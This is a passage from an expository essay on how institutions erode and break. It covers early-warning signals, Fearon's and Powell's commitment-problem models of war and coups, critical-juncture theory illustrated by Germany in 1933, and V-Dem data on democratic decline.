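An approaching fold in an institution may be detectable without knowing the equation. Ecologists noticed that a system near such a point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the equation with a = 1, a small disturbance fades at a rate of 3x² − 1, so it halves in 0.35 units of time when r is 0 and in about 3.7 when r is −0.38, just before the jump. New disturbances then arrive before the old ones have faded, so they accumulate and the variance of x rises, here to about ten times its level when r was 0.

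Carpenter and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested this on a whole lake. Over three years they gradually added predatory fish until the food web changed, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

Tests on human societies are fewer, and their results are less clear. Guttal and colleagues (2016) examined American and European stock markets over the past century and found that variability rose before major crashes, but recovery did not slow. They concluded that the crashes were probably not tipping points of this kind. Scheffer and colleagues (2021) used tree-ring dates to reconstruct building activity among the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest and found slower recovery before several upheavals.

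Both studies began with events known to have happened, and Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings (2012) identified a problem with this approach. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, they simulated systems whose underlying conditions never changed, so any collapse happened by chance. When they looked only at the runs that had collapsed, the usual warning signs turned up too often, although stability had not declined. A system that collapses by chance has to drift away from its resting point first, which can look like slow recovery and rising variance.

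Even a genuine signal can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose collapse follows in 10 out of 1,000 country-years, and the signal appears in 8 of those 10. If it also appears in a tenth of the other 990, it will give 99 false alarms, and only about one warning in thirteen will be right. A study of only the ten collapses would report a success rate of 80 per cent.

Governments of the kind Kuran describes are especially hard to monitor in this way. The method needs a measure that fluctuates a little in normal times, but where everyone publicly supports the government, public support would stay at 100 per cent even as thresholds fell. An analyst would need to follow something that people have less reason to fake, such as how long absences from work take to return to normal after a price rise.

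## Shifting power and the incentive to strike

Many institutions depend on a few organised actors, such as a ruler and his generals or a factory owner and her manager, who can negotiate with each other in a way that a crowd of protesters cannot negotiate with a government. When power is shifting from one to the other and both can see it, they could agree on new terms, but sometimes they fight instead. In the best-developed explanation, which comes from research on war, whether they fight depends on how fast power shifts.

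### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose two groups share a territory that yields 100 a year. A fight would permanently destroy 5 per cent of that income and give the rest to the winner. If one group has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 57 a year from a fight, and its opponent can expect 38. Any split that gives the stronger group between 57 and 62 leaves both groups at least as well off as they could expect to be from fighting.

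Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why sensible leaders ever miss such a split. One reason is that they disagree about who would win, and each has an incentive to bluff. But he showed that they may fight even if they agree on the odds and understand each other's motives perfectly, because an actor about to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its later strength. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that in this situation, called a commitment problem, both sides would prefer a guarantee to a fight, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising side was dominant.

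The declining side may strike because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, in Fearon's words, even if it does not expect an attack. The factory owner might dismiss her manager this year because next year she would be unable to run the business without him. Even if he sincerely promised to keep obeying her and she believed him, she would have no way to hold him to it.

In Fearon's example of 1914, German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it push harder in the Balkans, where Austria-Hungary was vulnerable. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself, since Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

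In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) found the same problem in models of coups, revolutions, civil wars and party politics. In each model, two sides divide a stream of income but cannot commit to future divisions. Either side can use some form of power to secure a share permanently, but doing so destroys part of the income. The share that each side could secure changes over time.

### How fast is too fast

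The declining side will fight if a simple condition holds. Let p be the rising side's chance of winning a fight now, and p′ its chance from next year on, so the declining side's chances are 1 − p and 1 − p′. A fight destroys a fraction d of all income, and the winner keeps the rest forever. With a discount factor δ, all future years together weigh W = δ/(1 − δ) times as much as this year.

If this year's income is 1, fighting now is worth (1 + W)(1 − p)(1 − d) to the declining side. If it waits, the rising side can offer it at most the whole of this year's income. From next year, the rising side will concede only what the declining side could then get by fighting, which is (1 − p′)(1 − d) a year. The declining side therefore fights if

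(1 + W)(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 + W(1 − p′)(1 − d), which rearranges to W(p′ − p) > p + d/(1 − d).

The left side is what the declining party loses in later years by waiting, and the right side is the most that a concession this year can offset.

With δ = 0.9, W is 9. If d = 0.05 and p = 0.1, the right side is about 0.15. If the rising side's chances jump from 0.1 to 0.4 at once, the left side is 2.7, so the declining side fights. If the same shift takes thirty yearly steps of 0.01, the left side is 0.09 at each step, so neither side fights.

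If the territory yields 100 a year, fighting now is worth 855 to the declining side. After the jump it could expect only 57 a year, which is worth 513 today. The rising side would have to pay it 342 this year to make waiting worthwhile, but the whole territory yields only 100. If power shifts in small steps instead, a payment of 94 is enough in the first year. The declining side's share then falls gradually to 66.5 in the thirtieth year and to 57 after that. It loses as much power as it would have in the jump, but each year's loss is small enough for the rising side to compensate.

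Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a stricter condition, because in his version the declining side makes the offers. In later years it can then keep everything that the two sides save by not fighting, so waiting is worth more to it. In the symbols used here, it fights if

W(p′ − p) > p + (1 + W)d/(1 − d).

The right side is now about 0.63 instead of 0.15. Fearon has the rising state make the demands, as in the simpler condition. The two versions give the same result for the single jump and for the thirty small steps, but different results for a shift of intermediate speed.

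| Path from 0.1 to 0.4 | W(p′ − p) at each step | Rising side sets later terms | Declining side sets later terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 2.70 | Fight | Fight |
| Ten yearly steps of 0.03 | 0.27 | Fight | No fight |
| Thirty yearly steps of 0.01 | 0.09 | No fight | No fight |

In the ten-step case, peace is worth only slightly more than fighting to the declining side, even when it sets the terms (about 859 versus 855). Powell's condition, stated more generally, is that bargaining must fail if power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could secure by force.

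These results assume that both sides see the shift coming and agree on the odds. They also assume that the rising side, which is still the weaker one, can make a concession today, but only out of today's income. Both sides are assumed to care only about average outcomes, and no court or outside power can enforce a long-term deal. A "year" in the model is the time between chances to revise the terms, so a ten-year shift counts as a single jump for two parties who can reopen a constitution only once a decade.

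Patience helped to keep the peace in the harbour example, but here it makes the declining side more eager to fight, because the more that side cares about the future, the more it has to lose by waiting. Powell's 2004 article explains that the usual models of repeated cooperation miss this because the parties play the same game every time, so neither side's power ever shifts.

### Ways to slow the shift

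Fearon points out that the rising side can have a reason to limit its growth or give away some sources of its strength, since this may save it from attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too, in this way. In the example above, where the rising side starts with a 10 per cent chance of winning, it could avoid a fight by holding its gain to about 1.7 percentage points in the first year, or to about 7 points if the declining side sets the later terms.

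The declining side could also prevent the fight if it could commit to resisting any increased demands later, because its bargaining position would then not deteriorate. But this threat is no more credible than the rising side's promise, because once the demands are made, the declining side will do better by giving in than by fighting.

### Giving way a little at a time

Two sides may bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

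Fearon showed in later work, which Powell sets out, that rational states will not fight as long as small concessions change the odds only slightly, because each demand is just small enough that resisting it is not worthwhile. The preceding argument, which suggests that small concessions lead to war, therefore does not hold in this case.

Suppose a group's chance of winning a fight for the whole territory equals its share of that territory, and fighting would cost it 100, one year's income from the whole territory. With a discount factor of 0.9, its neighbour can demand one more percentage point every year without giving the group a good reason to fight. A group that starts with half the territory will hold a tenth after forty years. Its chance of winning everything is then worth 100, the same as the cost of fighting, so the neighbour can take the rest at once and the group still has nothing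 to gain by fighting.

The result changes if a concession moves the odds sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass might. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can lead to war if the parties are patient enough. Powell finds this too strong. If war destroys a fixed fraction d of all income, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to lead to war, or about 5 percentage points when d is 5 per cent. In a political institution, losing control of the police or of the body that counts the votes may shift the odds this sharply, while most changes to appointments and budget lines probably do not.

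### When the rules lag behind strength

The rising side has its own reason to break the rules when its share under them is less than it could expect to win by force. Powell calls a state dissatisfied when p(1 − d) > q, where p is its chance of winning, d is the fraction of the total that fighting would destroy, and q is its present share.

If the rules in the thirty-step shift fixed the rising side's share at 12 a year and nobody could change them, that side would have no reason to fight in year 1, when it could expect only 9.5 a year from fighting. By year 4 its chance of winning would be 13 per cent, and fighting would yield slightly more than following the rules. But its odds would still be improving, so it would do best to wait until year 13, when its chance would be 22 per cent, and then strike. A declining side that foresaw this would rather fight in year 1, which is worth 855 to it,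 than wait, which is worth about 841.

When the parties could renegotiate every year, the same slow shift caused no fight. A slow shift is therefore safe only if the parties can adjust the terms as it happens. Under drift the terms stay fixed, so the gap between a side's share and its strength can keep growing. Applying the bargaining model to drift combines two separate theories, and research on neither has tested the combination.

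Research on relations between states supports part of the link. Powell (1996) found in a formal model that war is least likely when the distribution of benefits mirrors the distribution of power, and generally becomes more likely as the two diverge. He notes that this echoes the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who blamed the largest wars on an international order that still reflected the outcome of the previous such war.

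Strength here means the ability to win a fight, which can differ greatly from a group's size or what it deserves. Japan's under-represented city voters had no army and could press their case through courts and elections. Their grievance grew for decades without a violent break. To apply the model to an institution, an analyst would have to estimate what each side could gain by strikes, secession or a coup, and compare that with what the rules give it.

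### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler faces a version of this problem with his own army. An army strong enough to defeat his enemies is probably strong enough to depose him, but if he keeps it weak, he may lose the next war. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma.

Shifting power can increase generals' incentive to strike against their ruler. While an enemy threatens, the ruler needs his generals and will pay them well. Once the enemy has gone, he can cut their pay or disband their regiments, and he cannot credibly promise not to. The generals' power is then declining, so their best time to strike is before they lose their troops.

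R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argued in a 2015 article that the usual form of the dilemma needs refining, partly because a general who seizes power also has to face the enemy. Suppose a country is worth 100 to whoever rules it, and a general has a 60 per cent chance of a successful coup. With no enemy, a coup is worth 60 to him, so the ruler has to pay him at least that much. Now suppose an invasion is coming. The loyal army would have a 90 per cent chance of repelling it, but a coup would disrupt the army and reduce that chance to 70 per cent. The coup is now worth only 42 to the general, and the ruler can keep him loyal with a salary of 47, payable if the state survives.

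An army can be more dangerous after an external threat has passed, as Genoa's clans were after the emperor left in 1164. One response to this dilemma was Genoa's *podestà*, who served a short term and had a deferred salary.

### Reform or revolution

An actor whose promise is not credible can sometimes make it credible by giving up the power to break it. Powell summarises a theory of democratisation that Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built on this idea. A rich elite and a poor majority compete for control of the state. In most years an uprising would be too damaging to be worthwhile for the poor, but in an occasional crisis it becomes worthwhile. The elite would like to promise the poor lasting redistribution, but the crisis will probably be over next year, and the elite will then have no reason to keep the promise.

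Suppose a revolution would be worth 200 to the poor, and the elite can transfer at most 50 a year. If crises occur in one year out of ten and the elite pays only during crises, the poor can expect 50 now and an average of 5 a year afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 95, less than half the value of a revolution. Extending the vote solves the problem because the poor can then set taxes themselves. But the poor cannot make a binding promise to keep taxes low either, so the rich may launch a coup in a later crisis. Under some conditions, the country moves back and forth between democracy and dictatorship.

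Luo and Xi (2025), in *Institutional change and development from a dynamic perspective*, reformulate this theory around income inequality, which they measure by the share of the population that is poor. At middling levels of inequality, democratisation and revolution are both possible, and the outcome depends on the path a country has already taken. If this is right, one country could reform while another with the same inequality and the same kind of crisis broke apart, so even a perfect measurement of inequality would not be enough to predict which would happen.

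Luo and Xi also warn that inequality and institutions shape each other over time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of democracy on development. They add that the state may be partly independent of the dominant groups, whereas in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, whichever class holds power sets policy. Even the peaceful outcome can count as a rupture in the sense used here, since a government can change voting rights openly and within a single year.

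### Where power moves quickly enough

The most serious doubt about the theory is whether power ever shifts that fast. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause preventive war "exceedingly rare". Powell had also suggested that differences in economic growth are too small to cause war in this way, although he admitted that realistic values for such simple models are hard to find.

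Power can shift much faster inside a country. An election can turn a minority party into a majority overnight, and Powell considers the direct evidence strongest in this setting. Rui de Figueiredo studied parties that use rigid procedures to protect their policies from future governments, even though this makes the policies less effective. His model predicts that a party will do this when it holds office but expects to lose it for a long time. He found that fiscal conservatives in American states were significantly more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out individual spending items, when their political position was weak. They used law instead of force, and the result was layering rather than rupture.

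Civil wars can follow the same logic when a government is temporarily weak. In a model by Fearon that Powell describes, rebels reject a generous offer of self-government because they expect the state to recover soon and withdraw it. This helps explain why some civil wars last so long. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years. Mistaken beliefs about the other side's strength are unlikely to explain wars that long, since years of fighting should correct them.

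Power can also shift because one side decides not to attack. Fearon compares this with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would shoot the other in the back given the chance. Whoever holds back gives the other that chance. Powell shows that if attacking raises a side's chance of winning by f and being attacked lowers it by f, patient parties will fight whenever 2f(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of income a fight destroys. If d is 5 per cent, an f of just under 3 percentage points is enough. Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first has caused many wars on its own, since even the leaders of 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. This advantage probably matters more for coups, which depend on surprise.

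### Fights that need no shift between the two sides

Some breaks would occur even if the balance of power never shifted. Powell gives the example of a leader who is more likely to stay in office if he fights. Suppose a war would give his country an 80 per cent chance of taking all of a disputed territory and would destroy a tenth of its value. The country should accept 72 per cent of the territory rather than fight. But suppose the leader keeps 80 per cent of whatever the country has if he stays in office and 20 per cent if he loses office. If his chance of staying is 50 per cent after a peaceful settlement and 90 per cent after a victory, he would need about 107 per cent of the territory to prefer peace, which is more than the other side can offer.

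The cost of keeping the peace can also lead to war. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that if the United States had to bear the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely, it might have to consider starting a war at the best moment it could find. Suppose a side receives 70 a year but spends 20 guarding against attack, which leaves it 50. A fight it has a 60 per cent chance of winning would bring it 57 a year on average and remove the need for guards. In an institution, the equivalent expense might be the time and money rivals spend watching each other.

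Other writers argue that fights occur because some stakes cannot be divided, as when only one of two princes can be king. Powell replies that the princes could still draw lots. Suppose the kingdom is worth 100, a war would destroy 5 per cent of that value, and one prince has a 60 per cent chance of winning. War is then worth 57 to him and 38 to his rival, while drawing lots with the same odds is worth 60 and 40. But the loser of the draw still has his army and no reason to accept the result, so Powell treats indivisibility as another commitment problem. Venice came close to his solution when it used lots in choosing its Doge, since a clan that rejected the result would have faced all the others.

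### What the two sides know

Mistaken beliefs can cause a fight even when power is steady. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance. If "almost certain" means 90 per cent and a war destroys 5 per cent of what is at stake, Russia would have insisted on at least 85.5 per cent and Japan on at least 47.5 per cent. These demands add up to 133 per cent, so no settlement could have satisfied both. Fearon explains that Japan could not easily correct the Russian error. Russia would not have believed a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

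Better information does not always prevent a fight, though. Powell points out that Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure of his aims. It became more willing to fight as it grew more confident that nothing it was prepared to give would satisfy him.

A shift in power may also be hidden. In the example of the single jump, a declining side that does not see the jump coming will not fight, and next year it will have to accept much worse terms. A rising actor therefore has a reason to hide its growth. A declining actor that fears hidden growth may also attack a rival that is not growing.

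Whether the declining side fights also depends on when it discovers the shift. If it finds out when the rising side's chance of winning is 25 per cent and about to jump to 40, the left side of the simple condition is 1.35 and the right side about 0.30, so the declining side fights. If it finds out when the chance is already 39 per cent, the left side is only 0.09 and the right side about 0.44, so it settles for what it can get. Greif and Laitin expected parties who could see an institution weakening to reform it deliberately. In this model, seeing the change leads to agreement only if the remaining loss is small enough for the rising side to compensate, and a declining side that notices in the middle of a rapid shift is more likely to strike than one that never notices.

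## What decides the outcome once a break has begun

Bargaining models can predict when a declining side will strike, but not what will replace the arrangement it breaks. Critical-juncture theory addresses what comes next. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a period with a "substantially heightened probability" that people's choices will affect the outcome under study. The period must be short compared with how long its effects last, and the probability must be higher than before or afterwards. Leaders have more options during a juncture because the usual constraints on them weaken.

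### Germany in January 1933

Capoccia and Kelemen use the month before Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany as one example. No German government had held a dependable majority in parliament, the Reichstag, since March 1930. Chancellors ruled by emergency decrees, which the president, Paul von Hindenburg, had to sign. In November 1932 the Nazis and the Communists together won 296 of the 584 seats, so they could vote down any government but would never form one together.

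At the start of 1933, General Kurt von Schleicher was chancellor, and the Nazi vote had fallen from 37 per cent in July to 33 per cent in November. On 4 January Franz von Papen, a former chancellor whom Schleicher had helped to push out, secretly met Hitler in Cologne to discuss a joint government. On 23 January Schleicher asked Hindenburg to dissolve the Reichstag and delay the next election beyond the constitutional limit of sixty days. Hindenburg refused, and Schleicher resigned on 28 January. Two days later Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, after Papen had assured the president that conservatives would dominate the cabinet.

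The historian Henry Ashby Turner counts barely a dozen people whose decisions mattered in these thirty days, in a book that Capoccia and Kelemen treat as a model. He thinks a military regime was possible that month but a return to full democracy no longer was. The army could keep order, many officers disliked Hitler, and his party was losing votes. A useful counterfactual must be limited to options that the people involved had, considered and narrowly rejected. Schleicher's request meets this test, but a sudden landslide for the liberal parties would not.

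It is less certain that a military regime would have lasted. In December 1932 an army study concluded that the troops could not handle a Nazi and a Communist uprising at the same time. The study may have exaggerated the danger, since Schleicher used it to bring down Papen, but it is still some evidence against Turner's case.

Hitler's appointment as chancellor on 30 January 1933 was lawful, and only two other Nazis joined the cabinet. The open break came in the following weeks. On 28 February a decree suspended civil liberties, and on 23 March the Reichstag gave the cabinet the power to make laws on its own. The choices that most determined who would win were therefore made before most people could see a rupture.

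### Measuring a juncture

Capoccia and Kelemen rate how critical a juncture is by how far it raises the probability of an outcome and how short it is compared with its legacy. They combine the two in a formula:

score = (P₂ − P₁)/(1 − ln P₂) × ln(L/D).

P₁ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₂ is the probability afterwards. D is the length of the juncture and L is the length of its legacy. Dividing by 1 − ln P₂ lowers the score if the outcome is still uncertain when the juncture ends. Taking the logarithm of L/D keeps junctures from scoring highest just because they are old.

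The probabilities below are invented. The outcome is a lasting Nazi regime, and the legacy is twelve years, or 144 months.

| Possible juncture | P₁ | P₂ | Length in months | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1930 to January 1933 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 34 | 0.55 |
| January 1933 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1 | 1.64 |
| Late February to late March 1933 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.71 |

January 1933 scores highest, although the probability rises more over the whole period since 1930. This result depends heavily on P₁. If the chance of a Nazi regime was already 40 per cent at New Year, January's score falls to 0.66, below that of the weeks after the appointment. Two historians who disagree about January may therefore be disagreeing about P₁, which no document records. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula as a way to see what such arguments are about, and don't expect anyone to calculate real scores.

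They also use L inconsistently. In the formula it is the time between the juncture and the outcome, but in the German example it is how long the regime lasted. If the outcome is Hitler's takeover of the presidency in August 1934, L is only 18 months and the score for January is 0.96.

A juncture can also begin a transfer of control without rupture. One example, from Capoccia and Kelemen, is Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, in force from 1958, which let national judges ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official had suggested the clause, and the governments that accepted it did not foresee its effect. It brought the court a steady flow of cases and the support of national judges, which the court used to strengthen European law.

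The court's famous rulings of 1963 and 1964, which let individuals rely on European law in national courts and gave it priority over national law, count as far less critical. The court had the motive and the cases to make such rulings in almost any year, and the rulings did not become established across the member states until 1979.

### Junctures that end where they began

Hitler had already demanded the chancellorship after the election of 31 July 1932, and Hindenburg refused him on 13 August. Capoccia and Kelemen would count a near miss like this as a critical juncture if change was plausible and leaders seriously considered it. They reason that an open outcome could include a return to the old arrangement.

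This is why they measure P₁ at its lowest point. Suppose the chance of keeping Hitler out of office was 90 per cent before the July election, 50 per cent in early August and 85 per cent after Hindenburg's refusal. Comparing only the first and last figures shows a fall of only 5 points and hides the crisis. The refusal raised the chance by 35 points from its low point.

Near misses also help show which choices matter. In February 1932 armed supporters of the Lapua Movement, a far-right group in Finland, gathered at Mäntsälä and demanded a new government. The conservative president, Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, owed his election partly to the movement's supporters, but he told the rebels by radio to go home, and they did. This is an actual case of a president resisting the far right, whereas we can only speculate about what would have happened if Germany's president had done so in January 1933.

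A failed break can also have lasting effects. *Critical junctures* (Capoccia 2016) includes "near-missed institutional change" among the short-term political patterns that can shape institutions for a long time. After the failed Mäntsälä rebellion, the Finnish authorities banned the Lapua Movement under a law that the movement had demanded for use against communists.

Other scholars reserve the term "critical juncture" for a large, rapid and discontinuous change that leaves a lasting legacy, which would exclude these episodes. Collier and Munck (2022) defend this older definition in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*. It suits research on where present institutions came from, but the broader definition is better for predicting whether erosion will end in a break, because researchers can't learn what prevents breaks by studying only cases where one occurred.

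### Why loosening is not enough

Old rules can weaken without anything new replacing them. Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on what people can do, from productive conditions, which operate while the constraints are loose and determine what replaces them. Because of productive conditions, countries in similar crises end up with different institutions. These differences must then reinforce themselves after the juncture ends.

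Germany had the permissive conditions for months before January 1933. On 12 September 1932 the Reichstag voted against Papen's government by 512 to 42. Such a defeat would normally have brought in a new government, but the majority that rejected Papen could not agree on a successor, and he stayed in office into the autumn. When he proposed in early December to override the constitution by force, Hindenburg dropped him because of the army study. By then almost nothing held the old system in place, but no new system had emerged.

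The agreement between Papen and Hitler was the productive condition. Neither could have replaced the existing order alone, because Hitler had a mass following but could not get Hindenburg's signature, while Papen had Hindenburg's trust but hardly any votes.

The size of a shock is therefore a poor predictor of its result. In a chapter of Collier and Munck's volume, Sidney Tarrow compares the protests of the late 1960s in France, Italy and the United States. France had the most explosive crisis, but conservatives rolled back most of the changes and few legacies remained. The protests changed politics more in Italy and the United States.

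Soifer's distinction could easily become circular, because if a crisis produces no change, an analyst can always say that the productive condition was missing. To avoid this, the analyst must specify beforehand what a new arrangement would need. In Germany in late 1932, it needed the president's signature and either mass support or the army's backing, and anyone could have checked which politicians were close to meeting both requirements.

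### Who was placed to win

In *Informative Regress*, the political scientists Dan Slater and Erica Simmons (2010) use the term "critical antecedents" for earlier conditions that combine with events during a juncture to produce its outcome. They distinguish these from conditions that are only background and from those that would explain the outcome without the juncture. A critical antecedent doesn't cause the break by itself, but it helps determine who can exploit the break.

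In Germany, one such antecedent was probably the gradual conversion of Article 48 of the constitution, which let the president issue decrees in an emergency. The republic's first president used it against uprisings and during the currency crisis of 1923. From 1930 chancellors used it for ordinary legislation. The Reichstag passed 98 laws that year and the president issued 5 emergency decrees, compared with 5 laws and 66 decrees in 1932. The text of Article 48 had not changed, but the Reichstag had lost most of its effective control over legislation, and the choice of chancellor now depended on an 85-year-old president and the few people he listened to.

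This change moved the decision from a chamber where Hitler could not find a majority to a small circle where Papen could argue for him. It did not favour Hitler in particular, and in August 1932 it helped to keep him out. In July 1932 Papen had also removed the government of Prussia, the largest German state, and taken over its police. When Hitler took office, his colleague Hermann Göring gained control of the Prussian police and used them against the Nazis' opponents.

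Critical antecedents connect theories of gradual change to theories of abrupt change. Conversion, drift and layering may never cause a break, but they can determine whose choices matter if one occurs. But Finland also had a powerful president, so the concentration of power in one office cannot explain the German outcome without the German president's choices.

Capoccia and Kelemen argue that a tipping point is not a critical juncture, because accumulating pressure steadily raises the probability of an outcome and leaves no short period in which choices matter much more than usual. The fold equation for obedience and defiance suggests an exception. With a = 1 and r = 0, a disturbance has to lower x by 1 to cause a collapse, but at r = −0.38, lowering it by about 0.11 is enough. Slow erosion can thus make one person's decision matter more than it would have a few years earlier.

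### When one break follows another

A juncture may lead to another break instead of putting an institution on the new, stable and self-reinforcing path that the theory usually assumes. Michael Bernhard's *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence* (2015) shows this with Germany between 1918 and 1949. The monarchy fell in November 1918. The republic that followed lasted about fourteen years, the Nazi dictatorship twelve, and the Allied occupation four, until two German states emerged in 1949.

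January 1933 therefore resulted partly from what the juncture of 1918 had left unsettled. A country may also lack the features that, in Yang's theory, let some societies absorb a shock. An analyst who stops at the first rupture will miss this, and may mistake control that lasts only until the next rupture for lasting control.

The drafters of West Germany's 1949 constitution tried to remove one source of the problem. Under Article 67, parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor, so a majority that agrees only on removing the chancellor can no longer leave the country without a government, as one did in September 1932. The West German order has lasted, while East Germany collapsed after forty years. But West Germany also had foreign troops, Western allies and rapid economic growth, so it is hard to say how much the rule contributed.

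### How open is the choice?

Capoccia and Kelemen treat contingency, the possibility that events could have gone otherwise, as the essence of a juncture. In 2000, James Mahoney similarly described path dependence as a sequence in which contingent events start patterns with deterministic properties. Thelen and others object that this view exaggerates both how free people are during a break and how constrained they are afterwards. If people are free only during crises, change in ordinary times has to come from outside, and the account leaves out the politics of those years.

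In *How Institutions Evolve* (2004), Kathleen Thelen traced German vocational training from an 1897 law through two world wars and several regimes. Much of the system survived each rupture, while employers, craft associations and unions gradually changed its purpose in quieter periods. Capoccia and Kelemen, who defend the importance of critical junctures, also accept that a juncture for a political regime need not be one for every institution under it.

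Collier and Munck reply that most research on junctures already combines internal with external causes and accepts that much change is gradual. They and several of their contributors also reject contingency as part of the definition and would rather find out how free people were to choose in each case. Rachel Beatty Riedl and Kenneth Roberts therefore distinguish generative junctures, in which choices do more to cause the outcome, from activating ones, in which earlier conditions do more. They expect the strength of the surrounding institutions and the role of choice to determine whether change takes the form of a juncture, gradual adjustment or the repeated replacement of one set of rules by another.

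Calling a choice contingent doesn't prove that it caused what followed. David Waldner, another contributor, warns of "backdoor paths", in which a third factor causes both the supposed cause and its supposed effect. Mass unemployment may have made Hindenburg more willing to appoint Hitler and also made a dictatorship easier to establish. If so, unemployment would explain part of the link between the appointment and the dictatorship. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* argues more broadly that without a theory of causality, it is hard to know what researchers mean when they call an event a critical juncture for some outcome.

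In *Critical Event Analysis in Case Study Research* (2023), Laura García-Montoya and James Mahoney address both problems by asking separately whether an event was contingent and whether it was causally important. Hitler's appointment was fairly contingent, since many observers at the start of 1933 thought his chance had passed. Its causal importance depends on how likely a dictatorship under someone else was and how much it would have resembled his.

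The gradual accounts explain why a dozen people could decide Germany's future, and why so many of its institutions survived the decision. They explain less well why Hitler took power when his vote was falling, or why Hindenburg gave way in January after refusing in August. An account based on choice can explain the timing, but it assumes that these particular men had the power to choose. It is also of limited use while events are still going on, because no one can know how long a legacy will last until it ends.

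Timothy Scully's chapter on Chile in the Collier and Munck volume illustrates this last difficulty. Scully concluded that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, from 1973 to 1990, had not destroyed the country's strong political centre. But in December 2021, two months before the book came out, Chileans chose between a left-wing and a far-right candidate for president, neither from the coalitions that had governed since 1990. Scully may still be right about Pinochet, since the centre could have weakened for more recent reasons, but three decades had not been enough to settle the question.

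## How often slow erosion ends in a break

Most of the cases discussed so far ended in a famous crisis, so we can't tell from them how often slow erosion ends that way. To find out, researchers need a list of every institution that began to erode, including those that recovered and those whose decline attracted little attention. The best such list covers national democracies.

### Finding the declines

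V-Dem publishes an Electoral Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1. It rates countries on free and fair elections, the right to vote, freedom of association and expression, and whether elected officials really hold power. A related dataset, Episodes of Regime Transformation, lists the periods in which a country's score changed substantially. Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) used it in *How democracies prevail* to study declines that began in democracies. A decline starts with a fall of at least 0.01 in one year and counts as an episode if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when the score goes five years without another fall of at least 0.01, rises by 0.03 in a single year, or rises by 0.10 over five years.

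Suppose three countries start with a score of 0.70. The first loses 0.02 a year, so after five years it qualifies as an episode, which researchers date back to the first year. In the second, a coup cuts the score to 0.30 within months, which also counts as an episode. The third loses 0.009 a year for twenty years and ends at 0.52. That is almost twice the loss that qualified the first country, but it doesn't count as an episode because the score never fell enough in a single year. The episodes therefore include sudden collapses but leave out the slowest erosion.

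A related problem is that slow erosion can look in the data like a sudden break with no decline before it, as it does for Mali. Boese and colleagues write that outsiders saw Mali as one of Africa's model democracies while corruption, weak parties and an overpowering presidency were weakening it. The government had also undermined decentralisation, which helped to revive a rebellion in the north. Soldiers seized power in March 2012, weeks before a presidential election. Despite describing this earlier erosion, Boese and colleagues date both the start of the decline and the breakdown to 2012.

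### How many declining democracies break down

Democracies seldom begin to decline. Boese and colleagues found 96 episodes of decline in 64 countries between 1900 and 2019, out of 4,374 country-years in which one could have begun, which is a risk of 2.2 per cent a year. If that risk stayed constant, about two thirds of democracies would enter a decline within fifty years. But the risk has risen, with 59 of the 96 episodes beginning after 1992.

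Democracies usually do not survive a decline once it has begun. Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg updated the count in a January 2025 policy brief for the V-Dem Institute. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) looked instead at declines still under way at the end of 2025.

| Source | Declines counted | Broke down | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boese and colleagues | 84 that began and ended in 1900–2019 | 65 | 77% |
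| V-Dem Institute | 49 that began in 1994–2023 and have a known outcome | 41 | 84% |
| Nord and colleagues | 28 still under way in 2025 | 15 | 54% |

Eight of the thirteen countries that were still democracies had joined the list only in 2024 or 2025, so they had had little time to break down. The lower figure for 2025 therefore does not mean that democracies have become sturdier.

The number of survivors is also uncertain. Boese and colleagues counted nineteen democracies that declined without breaking down, a survival rate of 23 per cent. The 2025 brief counts nine, or 11 per cent, although it covers four more years. Part of the difference may arise because V-Dem recalculates its scores for all past years with every new edition, which can move a country close to a threshold into a different category.

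Boese and colleagues also compared the countries that survived with those that did not. Strong courts and a long experience of democracy were associated with fewer declines, and with fewer breakdowns once a decline had begun. Wealth was also associated with fewer declines, but they found no such link with breakdowns. With only nineteen survivors, the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit of wealth.

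### Crossing a line

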